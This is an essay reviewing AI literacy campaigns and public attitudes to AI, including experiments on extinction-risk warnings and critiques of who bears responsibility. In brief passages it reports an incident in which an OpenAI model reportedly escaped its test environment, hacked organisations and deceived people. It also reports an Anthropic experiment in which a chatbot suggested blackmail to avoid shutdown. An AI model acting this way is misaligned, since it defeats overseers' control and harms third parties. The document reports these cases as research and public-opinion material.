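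Britain's campaign has a similar economic purpose. In *AI Skills Boost*, written for the government body Skills England, Smith (2026) writes that too many people lack digital and AI skills for work, and that this is holding the country back from a possible £400 billion gain by 2030. Smith adds that people need confidence in using these skills. The government's accompanying benchmark, *AI foundation skills for work* (2026), covers responsible and ethical use as well as technical skills, and neither publication attributes distrust of AI to ignorance.

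A government could describe low public trust as a barrier to AI adoption without relying on the deficit model. If it responded only with a campaign about AI's benefits, however, it would be assuming that the public was at fault. It could instead publish the failure rates of the systems it buys, treating distrust as a reason to improve its own conduct.

China's campaign is more openly about getting people to use AI. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three ministries issued a work plan for improving digital literacy. According to China Cyberspace's summary, one of the plan's six areas is AI literacy, which covers AI education, the training of specialists, and the "popularization and application" of AI. The plan also calls for AI to develop safely, but under a separate heading. In April, China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy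 system* (2026) reported on an earlier education plan that provides for AI literacy teaching at every stage of schooling and for society as a whole.

Yan and Hu, who work at China's research institute for science popularisation, explicitly link AI literacy to adoption. The government wants new AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 90% by 2030, and they argue that success will depend on citizens' abilities as well as on computing power, models and devices. They describe industrial workers as having "low understanding, high anxiety", which comes closer than any of the official documents to explaining fear by ignorance. They have the opposite worry about older people, many of whom know nothing about AI and may trust it blindly. They want workers to practise alongside intelligent machines, and older people to learn to spot the faked faces and voices that fraudsters use. Such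 training might reduce workers' anxiety while making older people more suspicious.

Other Chinese commentators disagree about how much familiarity with AI can achieve. Xu Kun, president of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argues in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *专家解读｜以全民数字素养与技能提质升级夯实网络强国建设根基* (2026) that frequent use of AI does not alone teach people to recognise fabricated output or bias. Guangming Daily's *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026) recommends lectures and media coverage to guide the public towards a "rational understanding" of AI. The phrase implies that current opinion is not rational enough, but it may refer to excessive trust as much as fear, since the article also warns that relying on AI could weaken people's capacity for deep thought.

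### What AI companies teach and say

Governments depend on industry for some of the teaching. Trump's order directs agencies to seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and charities to produce materials for schools, and to draw on contributions companies have promised. The Department of Labor plans to work with the many companies that have signed a White House pledge to provide free AI education resources. In Britain, industry partners are writing the free courses for the government's programme, based on its benchmark.

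OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also offer schools training sessions in how to use their AI tools, according to *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, an Associated Press report by Gecker and Bynum (2026). This training isn't an example of the deficit model, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about why other people dislike the product. The risk is that a lesson on writing better prompts can be accurate without ever covering whether pupils should be writing the essay themselves. A company that sells the tool has little reason to raise that question, which is an argument for having somebody else set the syllabus.

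Company leaders also try to calm the public directly. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports several attempts, mostly about jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that employers were using AI as an excuse for layoffs. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted that AI would create a labour shortage.

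In these remarks, the speakers call a common fear mistaken, but they do not say that people have it because they do not understand AI. Huang comes nearest, since he implies that employers have misled the public about the reasons for layoffs. Even then, people would lack knowledge of employers' motives, which a lesson on how chatbots work would not supply. Altman also admitted that OpenAI had been wrong about AI's social and economic effects. The advisers in Cumbria made no such admission in 1986, and Altman deserves some credit for his, but it also gives listeners a reason to be cautious about his next forecast.

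Another explanation of public hostility blames "doomers", people who predict that AI will cause a catastrophe. This is closer to the deficit model, because it treats fear as the result of bad information that better information would correct. Its proponents need to show that the predictions are wrong and that they caused the fear. A nurse who has never heard these predictions may still dislike AI because her hospital's new software wastes her time.

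### Schools that teach pupils to trust chatbots less

Some American schools are using AI literacy to reduce trust in AI. Before the 2026 school year, Gecker and Bynum watched a demonstration for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, in which an AI tool drew a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", put a country called "Africa" where Libya should be, and misspelt dozens of other names. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, whose organisation AI for Education trains teachers and pupils, recommended the exercise to anyone who wanted children "not to over trust these tools".

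Charleston's course for pupils uses familiar tasks, such as getting help with a research paper, to show that a chatbot may invent studies and present them with complete confidence. It tells pupils to verify every fact and warns them not to share personal information, because companies may store conversations, train on them or let them leak. Someone who takes the course could therefore come away with a new and well-founded worry.

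The district also sought the views of teachers, pupils and parents on its AI policy. Pupils in focus groups said that nearly everyone was using AI without guidance and that they wanted clear rules. Utah has trained more than 7,000 teachers in a year, and its training likewise begins with how AI works, including its bias and its tendency to make things up. Gecker and Bynum found growing agreement among educators that AI literacy includes more than using AI and writing good prompts. The Fulcrum's *We're teaching kids to use AI for jobs* (2026) goes further, arguing that pupils should learn to question AI as citizens as well as future employees.

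The map with Egypt misspelled is a good way to begin a lesson, but pupils need to learn more from it than that one mistake. A pupil who learns only that AI cannot spell Egypt may conclude that the warning is out of date when a newer model draws the map perfectly. Puppart and Aru found that general warnings can also make pupils warier of good advice. Charleston's instruction to verify facts is more useful than a low opinion of chatbots, because it gives pupils a way to tell which answers are wrong.

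### Which programmes treat fear as ignorance

The table shows how these programmes and Yan and Hu's essay do on the four-question test. A programme fails if the answer to all four questions is clearly yes, but it passes if all it does is supply missing knowledge.

| Programme or text | Says people lack knowledge | Explains their attitude by this | Expects information to win them over | Leaves the sponsor nothing to learn or change | Result |
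|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly | Mixed |
| Department of Labor framework | Yes | No | No | No | Pass |
| NSF programme | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
| Britain's AI Skills Boost | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Pass |
| China's May 2026 work plan | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
| Yan and Hu's essay | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
| Charleston's school programme | Yes | Yes, for trust | Yes, to trust less | No | Mixed |

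None of them fails, but the executive order does worst on whether the sponsor might learn anything, because it gives task force seats only to officials and makes no provision for hearing parents or pupils who object. The Department of Labor does better because it asks for feedback and promises to revise its framework, although it names employers, training providers and agencies among those it consulted, but not workers. Three of the official programmes get a "partly" for trying to win people over because the American and Chinese governments both want more people to use AI.

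Charleston meets more of the criteria for the deficit model than the government programmes do, because its teachers assume that pupils trust chatbots too much because they have not seen them fail. This assumption is easier to defend than the claim that people fear AI because they do not understand it. Pupils' trust is partly a belief that chatbots are accurate, which a teacher can test by checking an answer in front of the class. No similar demonstration would show a clerk that she is wrong to worry about her job.

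### Whether using AI makes people like it

The main objection to this view is that people may use AI because they already like it, rather than come to like it by using it. People who enjoy new technology try chatbots early and people who dislike the idea stay away, so a survey would find users more favourable even if using AI had changed nobody's mind. A person's work could also explain both their use of AI and their opinion of it. An estate agent who saves an hour a day on property descriptions has reason to use AI and to like it, while an illustrator who has lost clients to image generators may know the software equally well and hate it.

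People can use AI without approving of it. In Yan and Hu's own data, 66.2% of the industrial workers said they could use AI proficiently, although strong opposition was most common in this group. American opinion has also become less favourable, contrary to the theory that familiarity brings acceptance. TechRadar reports Pew Research Center polling that found the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%. Chatbots became part of ordinary life during this period, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

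This trend does not show that using AI makes people dislike it. News of layoffs or deepfakes may have outweighed good experiences, and opinion might have fallen further if fewer people had used AI. People who hold the view can add that most of this use came without teaching. Gecker and Bynum mention studies in which most teenagers use AI for schoolwork but very few say they understand it technically or have had formal training. If understanding rather than use reduces fear, the theory has hardly been tested. But this reply gives up the claim that using AI is enough to reduce fear.

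Liking AI and using it can strengthen each other. Someone curious about a chatbot tries it, likes it more after getting a useful answer, and uses it again. Researchers could measure how much using AI improves people's opinion of it by recruiting people who have never used it, giving a randomly chosen half an app and some help with it, and asking everyone's opinion of AI before and after.

The man who cannot read his post does not need to wait for the result. He can try the app on an unimportant letter, see whether it helps, and stop if he dislikes it. His fear was about what this app does, so trying it and learning how it works can settle the matter for him, whatever the average result for other people. This reply is much weaker for fears about mass unemployment or losing control of advanced AI, because he would learn almost nothing about either from a year of pleasant experience with a reading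 app.

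## The view that people are too calm about AI because they do not know the risks

Many researchers and campaigners who warn about advanced AI think the public worries too little. They believe most people have never heard that leading specialists fear AI could cause human extinction, and would demand strict limits if they had. This is the reverse of the claim that people fear AI because they do not understand it.

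The best-known attempt to spread the warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "it" they mean superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

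Some of the warnings come from people who have left AI companies. Jeffrey Ladish resigned from Anthropic in 2022 and later founded a research group. He decided there was now plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but too few people explaining it to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes him advising content creators on how to explain this research, at the end of their eight-week fellowship.

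ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, makes the fullest case for this view. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that "awareness is the bottleneck". They say that people easily grasp why it is dangerous to build something very powerful that nobody understands or can predict, and that "a single honest conversation" is often enough to win someone's support. They blame the experts for keeping quiet. For example, Sam Altman once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When an American senator asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment.

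ControlAI's best evidence comes from its work with politicians. ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and that many had never heard of the risk before. But lawmakers who accept a meeting may be more sympathetic than those who decline. The statement they endorse is also milder than ControlAI's own position. It warns that superintelligence would compromise security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but does not mention a ban.

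Miotti and his co-authors expect little opposition once people are informed, because almost nobody wants to die. But two people who want to live may disagree about whether the chance of extinction is one in two or one in ten thousand, and about how much medical progress they would give up to reduce it. Telling them that some experts are worried does not resolve either disagreement.

### Learning that experts agree

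The idea that people will want action once they know what experts fear resembles the gateway belief model, a theory from climate communication. Suppose a woman thinks climate scientists are evenly divided over whether humans are warming the planet, and a campaign tells her that nearly all of them agree that we are. According to the model, she first corrects her estimate of scientific agreement. She then becomes surer that the problem is real and more worried about it, which makes her more willing to support policies against it, even if she learns no atmospheric physics.

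Dan Kahan, who led the study of science literacy and climate change, expected people to dismiss such messages when they conflicted with their group's values. Most experiments have not found that the messages backfire, although the results are mixed. Political resistance may also be weaker for AI, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that Americans' perceptions of AI are less polarised than those of climate science.

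The deficit model fits AI badly because experts disagree about how great the risk is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. ControlAI acknowledges this disagreement in a footnote to *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, saying that the only thing most experts can agree on is that superintelligence will not kill us if nobody builds it. That would be true of any technology, so it does not show how great the risk is.

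A campaigner could still say, accurately, that half of these researchers put the risk at 5% or more. People should know this, but it may not alarm them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans by the research group AI Impacts. Before seeing any argument, respondents put the risk at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. Of the arguments they were then shown, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising their estimates. A reader of the results suggested that this argument had mentioned 5% as an example, and that people had moved their higher figures towards it. If so, telling people what experts think could make some of them calmer.

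Messages about expert consensus can also increase support for AI, as they did in two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which drew on the gateway belief model. A ministry promoting AI in hospitals could therefore use the same method as a campaigner warning of extinction.

AI scientists' reputation also complicates their warnings about risk. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) compared opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It found that AI scientists had the worst reputation, mainly because people believed their work causes unintended consequences. Those who believe this might take AI scientists' warnings seriously, or might doubt whatever they say.

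### What happens when people hear a warning

Several experimental studies have tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk change opinions. The largest also tested the common objection that such warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

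The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distract readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read such headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not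 make readers forget about bias or job losses, but the experiments did not test whether years of such headlines would divert the attention of journalists or legislators.

Longer and more forceful texts can also change opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave one group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in the final sample changed their views substantially. The researchers included this group mainly to check that a single session could shift opinions. They also paid participants and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, so these people read the excerpts more carefully than most people read the news.

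Warnings seem to affect newcomers most. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% did not change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

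The audience was small and had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Even so, the estimates people gave before the talk count against the awareness theory. People who already knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who did not. If hearing the arguments makes people worry, the first group should have started out more worried. The estimates may have been similar because newcomers who choose to attend a talk on human extinction are already unusually worried.

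The effect of an argument may also depend on whether people hear the other side. In AI Impacts' main poll, arguments without replies raised estimates of the risk by about 1.3% on average, with 20% of people moving up and 15% moving down. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. AI Impacts calls its poll "small and scrappy", but the reversal matters because people outside an experiment will hear replies, including from political groups funded by AI companies and investors, which already attack the "doomers".

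Experts, who have usually heard both sides, are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports only a slight trend towards greater concern after AI experts read texts about AI safety, and the trend was too weak to show that the reading had any effect.

### Which warnings people find persuasive

Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, on six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction came last.

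This ranking cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did worry people, and a message can do that and still come last. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that concern with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer letters to lawmakers than its score suggests.

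A real incident may convince people of AI's risks more than a prediction does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans turned a dial to show how they felt about a message while listening to it. In July, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

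Engagious gives no figures for this change, and it altered other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain the whole change. Still, the result supports a modest version of the awareness theory. These people had lacked evidence that AI could behave in this way, and their opinion changed when they were given it. Being told that important people were worried had not been enough for the conservatives.

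### Whether the effects last or lead to action

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in the same session as the warning, so their results do not show whether the change lasted. ControlAI relies on repeated exposure. It assumes, from a marketing rule of thumb, that the average person must see each of its messages seven to ten times to remember it.

There is even less evidence about behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but their main article gives no result for it. None of these experiments measured votes. ControlAI's figures do cover real actions. More than 30,000 people have used its tools to send over 200,000 messages to lawmakers. However, only about 2% of its 180,000 subscribers act when it emails asking them to, and subscribers have already heard the warning and signed up to hear more. About 2,000 supporters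 have agreed to spend five minutes a week on the campaign.

We learn even less from view counts, which measure what people click on, not what they believe or do afterwards. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the creators at Ladish's event about one that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

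### How worried people already are

The public does not seem calm about AI. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported in October that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economry seventh in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Fears about AI had never before reached the top ten. The university collected the answers in the spring, before local opposition to data centres hardened.

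People outside the United States are also concerned about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support in every country for regulating AI. When participants chose between hypothetical sets of rules, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky.

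Campaigners can answer that these people are worried about elections and the economy when they should be worried about extinction. Miotti and his co-authors argue that a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures, and that only people who understand the danger of extinction will accept the economic and military sacrifices a ban would require. But many people also say they are worried about losing control of AI, around 60% in various polls according to Trippenbach and colleagues. In one poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement in another American survey. Poll results on AI vary with whom pollsters ask and how they ask.

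People can share this concern without making it a priority. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Some of those who rejected the extinction statement told Rethink Priorities that other threats were more urgent. People who do make it a priority may doubt that anything can be done about it, and those who think something can be done may still not act.

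A bus driver might tell a pollster that there is a one in ten chance of AI wiping out humanity, then vote for whichever candidate promises cheaper fuel. He may not believe the number he gave. He may believe it but think that no politician can stop AI, or he may be more concerned with filling his tank this week. A leaflet about experts' fears of extinction would not change any of this, because he has already heard about them.

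Engagious also found that participants supported all six of the safety policies it tested, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want these policies may not need to frighten people. But support for a kill switch does not show that people would accept a ban on superintelligence, which would mean giving up much more.

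### Why frightening people may not be enough

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. According to the extended parallel process model, an influential theory, people who receive such a message judge whether the danger is serious and could affect them, and whether they could do anything that would work against it. If they believe both, they try to deal with the danger. If the danger seems serious but nothing seems to help, they deal with their fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

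Most of this research is about health, where people can often protect themselves. A smoker who fears cancer can ring a clinic for help quitting. Frightening health messages are generally somewhat persuasive, and they work better with practical advice. People cannot protect themselves from superintelligence by changing their habits. To expect their own action to help, they would have to believe that their email will influence a lawmaker, that the lawmaker can get a law passed, and that companies and foreign governments will obey it.

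Focus group participants raised these doubts. Some liberals expected companies to break any rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China, although most of them supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. ControlAI pairs its warnings with an action, contacting a lawmaker, but people may doubt that it will work.

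Trippenbach and colleagues make the stronger claim that reminders of death cause people to defend their existing beliefs and reject the message, so they think a slogan such as "everyone dies" will fail with most of the public. Their evidence comes largely from other subjects, including cancer care and advertising. In the experiments on AI, extinction headlines and the Harvard talk both increased concern, which counts against the claim. An account based on doubts about the response fits the evidence better, because it allows for people who are worried but do nothing.

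### Warning people without asking them first

People cannot weigh a danger they have not heard of, so a one-way warning can be legitimate. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam, for example, should tell the village below at once, without first consulting the villagers about their views on dams. Withholding such a warning for fear of causing alarm would repeat the mistake officials made in Cumbria.

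Critics reply that extinction from AI is speculative, unlike a defect that anyone can inspect. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called such talk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss present risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to that editorial, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction in public even if most experts think it unlikely, but it does not determine how much we should give up to prevent it.

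The engineer's duty to warn the villagers does not entitle her to a particular reaction. They may ask how deep the crack is and whether another engineer has looked at it. Some may decide to stay because they have nowhere else to go. If she concludes from this that they cannot have understood her, she has gone beyond warning them and assumed the deficit model.

### Two warnings and the four questions

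The 2023 extinction statement is ordinary advocacy, not an example of the deficit model. Its signatories do not say that the public lacks knowledge or that ignorance explains anyone's calm, so the answers to the first two questions are no. They presumably hoped that their names would persuade people, so the answer to the third is a partial yes. The statement does not invite a reply, but it leaves open what governments should do.

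ControlAI's plan comes much closer to the deficit model. Miotti and colleagues say that politicians and the public do not know about the risk, and treat this as the main reason why countries have not moved towards a ban. They also expect information to change people's minds, since they think only an "extreme minority" would gamble on superintelligence after considering the danger. The answers to the first three questions are therefore yes. Miotti and colleagues blame experts for the public's ignorance and have a high opinion of people's ability to understand, but neither view changes these answers.

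On the fourth question, ControlAI is willing to learn about its methods. It tests its advertisements and admits that its plan may fail. But it chose its aim and its subject in advance, and it counts staff time spent promoting issues such as job loss or autonomous weapons as a failure. If a lawmaker said she was more worried about her constituents' jobs, ControlAI's main measure would record only that she had not signed.

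ControlAI may still be right about the many lawmakers who had never heard of the risk. Its theory is less able to explain why half of the lawmakers it briefs in Britain do not go on to support the campaign. They have had an honest conversation about the risk, so lack of awareness can no longer be the reason.

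## The view that public concern is a judgement about who controls AI

Many social scientists think people judge AI largely by the organisations behind it: what these organisations stand to gain, how they have behaved before, and whether anybody can make them change course. They see this as the main reason for concern, and think it is missed by those who explain the public's attitude by what it knows about the technology, whether they consider the public too afraid or too calm. If the social scientists are right, a lesson in how AI works does not address people's main concern, just as the surgery's film would not have addressed the patient's objection to a private company holding her appointment history.

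### From Wynne to AI

The argument began in research on other sciences. The sheep farmers Wynne studied judged what officials told them about caesium by the officials' record. Wynne later added that people depend on expert institutions whether or not they trust them, so they may act as if they trust an institution because they have no practical alternative. A jobseeker who lets an employer's software analyse her video interview may have no confidence in the software and agree only because she wants the job.

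One response to this criticism was public engagement, in which scientists and officials discuss a technology with lay people instead of only informing them. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) looked back on two decades of debate about engagement. They described it as a necessary but insufficient part of opening up science and its governance, and conceded that critics could accuse its advocates, themselves included, of promising too much. Their caution about science in general applies easily to AI, because a company could hold public meetings about its next model and still make every decision alone.

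The American research institute Data & Society wants people to have more influence over decisions about AI. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) announced its AI Civics programme, which will teach people how to affect those decisions, much as civics lessons teach them how government works. Examples of such influence include workers who bargain over AI in the workplace, activists who use local permit procedures to influence the building of data centres, and parents who press schools to change what they buy. Data & Society also hopes to work with libraries on guides to how local governments use AI.

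Data & Society says that people have asked for this. At public events it ran with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025, even people who used AI for daily tasks were uneasy about its hidden costs, and many wanted to know how they could act together. People who attend such events are probably more politically engaged than most, so we can't tell from this how common their attitude is. Helen Margetts comments on a broader survey, of 3,727 British adults, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. She says that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it. But people who already like AI may also be more willing to believe that somebody is regulating it well.

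Similar ideas appear in work on critical AI literacy, which means teaching people who builds AI, in whose interest and under what rules, as well as how to use it. *Why critical AI literacy matters* (Quan-Haase, Willis and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of AI literacy published between 2015 and 2024 and concludes that AI literacy should include informed decision-making and resistance to "technological coercion". An example might be a clinic that refuses to see patients unless they let AI software record the appointment.

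Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, argues that explaining algorithms is a good start but not enough. Her main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to decide which families were likely to be committing fraud. It was biased against people who were not Dutch or had a second nationality. The authorities wrongly demanded money from thousands of carers, many of whom fell into poverty or lost custody of their children, and the government eventually resigned. Many scholars concluded that the authorities should have made the algorithm explainable before using it. Stamboliev replies that this conclusion treats the scandal as a problem of obscure software and leaves out who had the power to use, explain or challenge the algorithm.

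An explanation would still have helped. A mother who learnt that her second nationality had raised her score would have had evidence of discrimination years before the scandal broke. But she would also have needed an official who had to listen to her and could stop the demands for money while she appealed.

### Who is responsible when a chatbot is wrong

Critics also object that AI literacy can shift responsibility for harm onto users. O'Byrne (2026), in *AI Literacy, AI Illiteracy, and the Trouble With Naming the Gap*, argues that calling people "AI illiterate" draws attention away from badly designed systems, opaque algorithms and institutions that press people to use AI without supporting them. If people blame an accident on an uninformed user, the remedy is to inform users, and nobody asks why the developer released the system or why the regulator allowed it.

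Suppose a council's website has a chatbot that answers questions about housing support. A tenant asks how long she has to appeal against a cut in her payments. The chatbot's answer is three months, but the limit is one month. She appeals in the seventh week, the council rejects the appeal as late, and she loses £1,900. A line under the chat window warned that answers might be wrong, and a letter she had at home gave the correct deadline. The firm that supplied the chatbot had found in tests that it got one deadline in twenty wrong. The council knew this but launched the chatbot anyway, and closed its telephone helpline in the same month. The regulator had received complaints about similar chatbots and done nothing.

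| Who | If the problem is the tenant's lack of AI literacy | If the problem is how others built, used and regulated the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | She should have known that chatbots make things up, and checked the letter | She reasonably relied on her own council's website |
| Supplier | It did its part by printing a warning | It sold a chatbot for questions that it knew the chatbot often got wrong |
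| Council | It should offer residents a course on using chatbots | It accepted a known risk on residents' behalf and closed the helpline that could have corrected the mistake |
| Regulator | It should pay for public education about AI | It should have acted on the earlier complaints |

The second reading is more convincing, mainly because the council could have prevented the harm most easily. If 2,000 residents a year ask about deadlines, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer. A course that reached a tenth of residents and persuaded half of those to check would protect about five of the 100. The council could protect nearly all of them by having the chatbot show the official page on deadlines instead of writing its own answer.

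However, the tenant did have the right date in her drawer, and a course might have prompted her to look. Even if she could have been more careful, the council could still owe her the full £1,900. Teaching people to check answers shifts responsibility onto them only when an organisation does this instead of fixing the fault. The council would be passing its problem on to residents if it responded to her complaint only by publishing a guide to using chatbots wisely, but not if it also accepted her late appeal and corrected the chatbot's deadlines.

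Data & Society believes this kind of shift is already happening in the job market. It compares AI literacy to media literacy, which it says placed the blame for disinformation on individual social media users. It also describes research in Atlanta by Anuli Akanegbu, who argues that government and industry deliberately keep the meaning of AI literacy vague, so workers never know which skills would be enough and a mostly Black workforce is blamed for being out of work. Vague standards could well have this effect, but it is harder to show that anyone intended it. Officials may also be vague because AI changes quickly or because they cannot agree.

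Official texts differ on who should bear the burden. The US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* states that workers "remain responsible" for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI. This is reasonable advice for someone who chooses to let a chatbot draft a report, but less reasonable for someone whose manager requires it and allows no time for checking. The EU places its literacy duty on organisations, which shows that a literacy policy need not make the individual responsible. However, even this duty does not require anybody to improve a bad system.

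### Whether AI literacy frameworks train careful consumers

Lund and Teel (2026) make a more specific, checkable criticism in *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, where they distinguish consumers of AI from agents. A consumer evaluates AI's answers carefully and uses them responsibly, but takes the system itself as given. An agent also asks why the system presents a subject as it does and whose knowledge it leaves out, and can take part in governing it.

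Technical skill does not make someone an agent in this sense. A programmer who uses AI only to work faster is still a consumer. A pensioner with no technical training acts as an agent if she asks a chatbot for the usual view of a land dispute, then for a dissenting view, and then for the perspectives missing from its training data. Lund and Teel recommend this technique and call it counter-prompting. The last question is risky because a chatbot may invent an answer about its training data, and the pensioner cannot check it.

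In July 2026 they published a comparison of four AI literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, the UN's education agency UNESCO, and, written jointly, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They concluded that all four treat the learner as a careful and responsible user of AI's outputs. They found no substantive discussion of participation in governance, the politics of training data or the conditions in which AI produces knowledge. The comparison is one paragraph long and uses no scoring scheme, so its conclusions are worth checking against the frameworks themselves.

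The Department of Labor's framework fits their description best. The department wants workers to know that every AI system reflects human decisions about data and goals, but only so that they understand where human judgement is still essential. Workers should also follow their employer's rules on AI and know how to report misuse, but they do not learn how to influence those rules. A warehouse worker could master the framework without learning that a union can bargain over monitoring software. The department encourages some workers to build AI tools or start businesses, so "consumer" does not quite describe them, but building a tool is different from having a say in the tools one's employer chooses.

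Lund and Teel are also right about the Penn State framework, although this is less obvious. According to its general description, the university should address AI's effects on labour and democracy and foster civic engagement, but none of the 20 learning outcomes requires anyone to take part in a decision about AI. The closest outcomes are understanding the policies relevant to one's role and considering the perspectives of people with a stake in an ethical problem. A lecturer could therefore plan a course from the list of outcomes and leave out civic engagement.

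Lund and Teel are wrong about UNESCO. Miao and Shiohira (2024), in *AI competency framework for students*, say that students, as citizens, will have to help adapt AI standards and regulations. Even at the lowest of the three levels, which is meant for all students, they suggest a mock trial in which pupils consider why anyone would build the systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits. They also want pupils to discuss whether developers should train language models on data from local communities. This is a discussion about the politics of training data, which Lund and Teel could not find.

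A weaker form of their criticism does apply to UNESCO. The competency "Citizenship in the era of AI" belongs to the highest level, where students also deliberate on how to adapt regulations. Miao and Shiohira expect many pupils to stop at the level below for lack of interest, time or opportunity. Pupils who enjoy building AI systems are therefore the most likely to practise helping to govern them, though pupils who dislike AI may have just as much to say about the rules.

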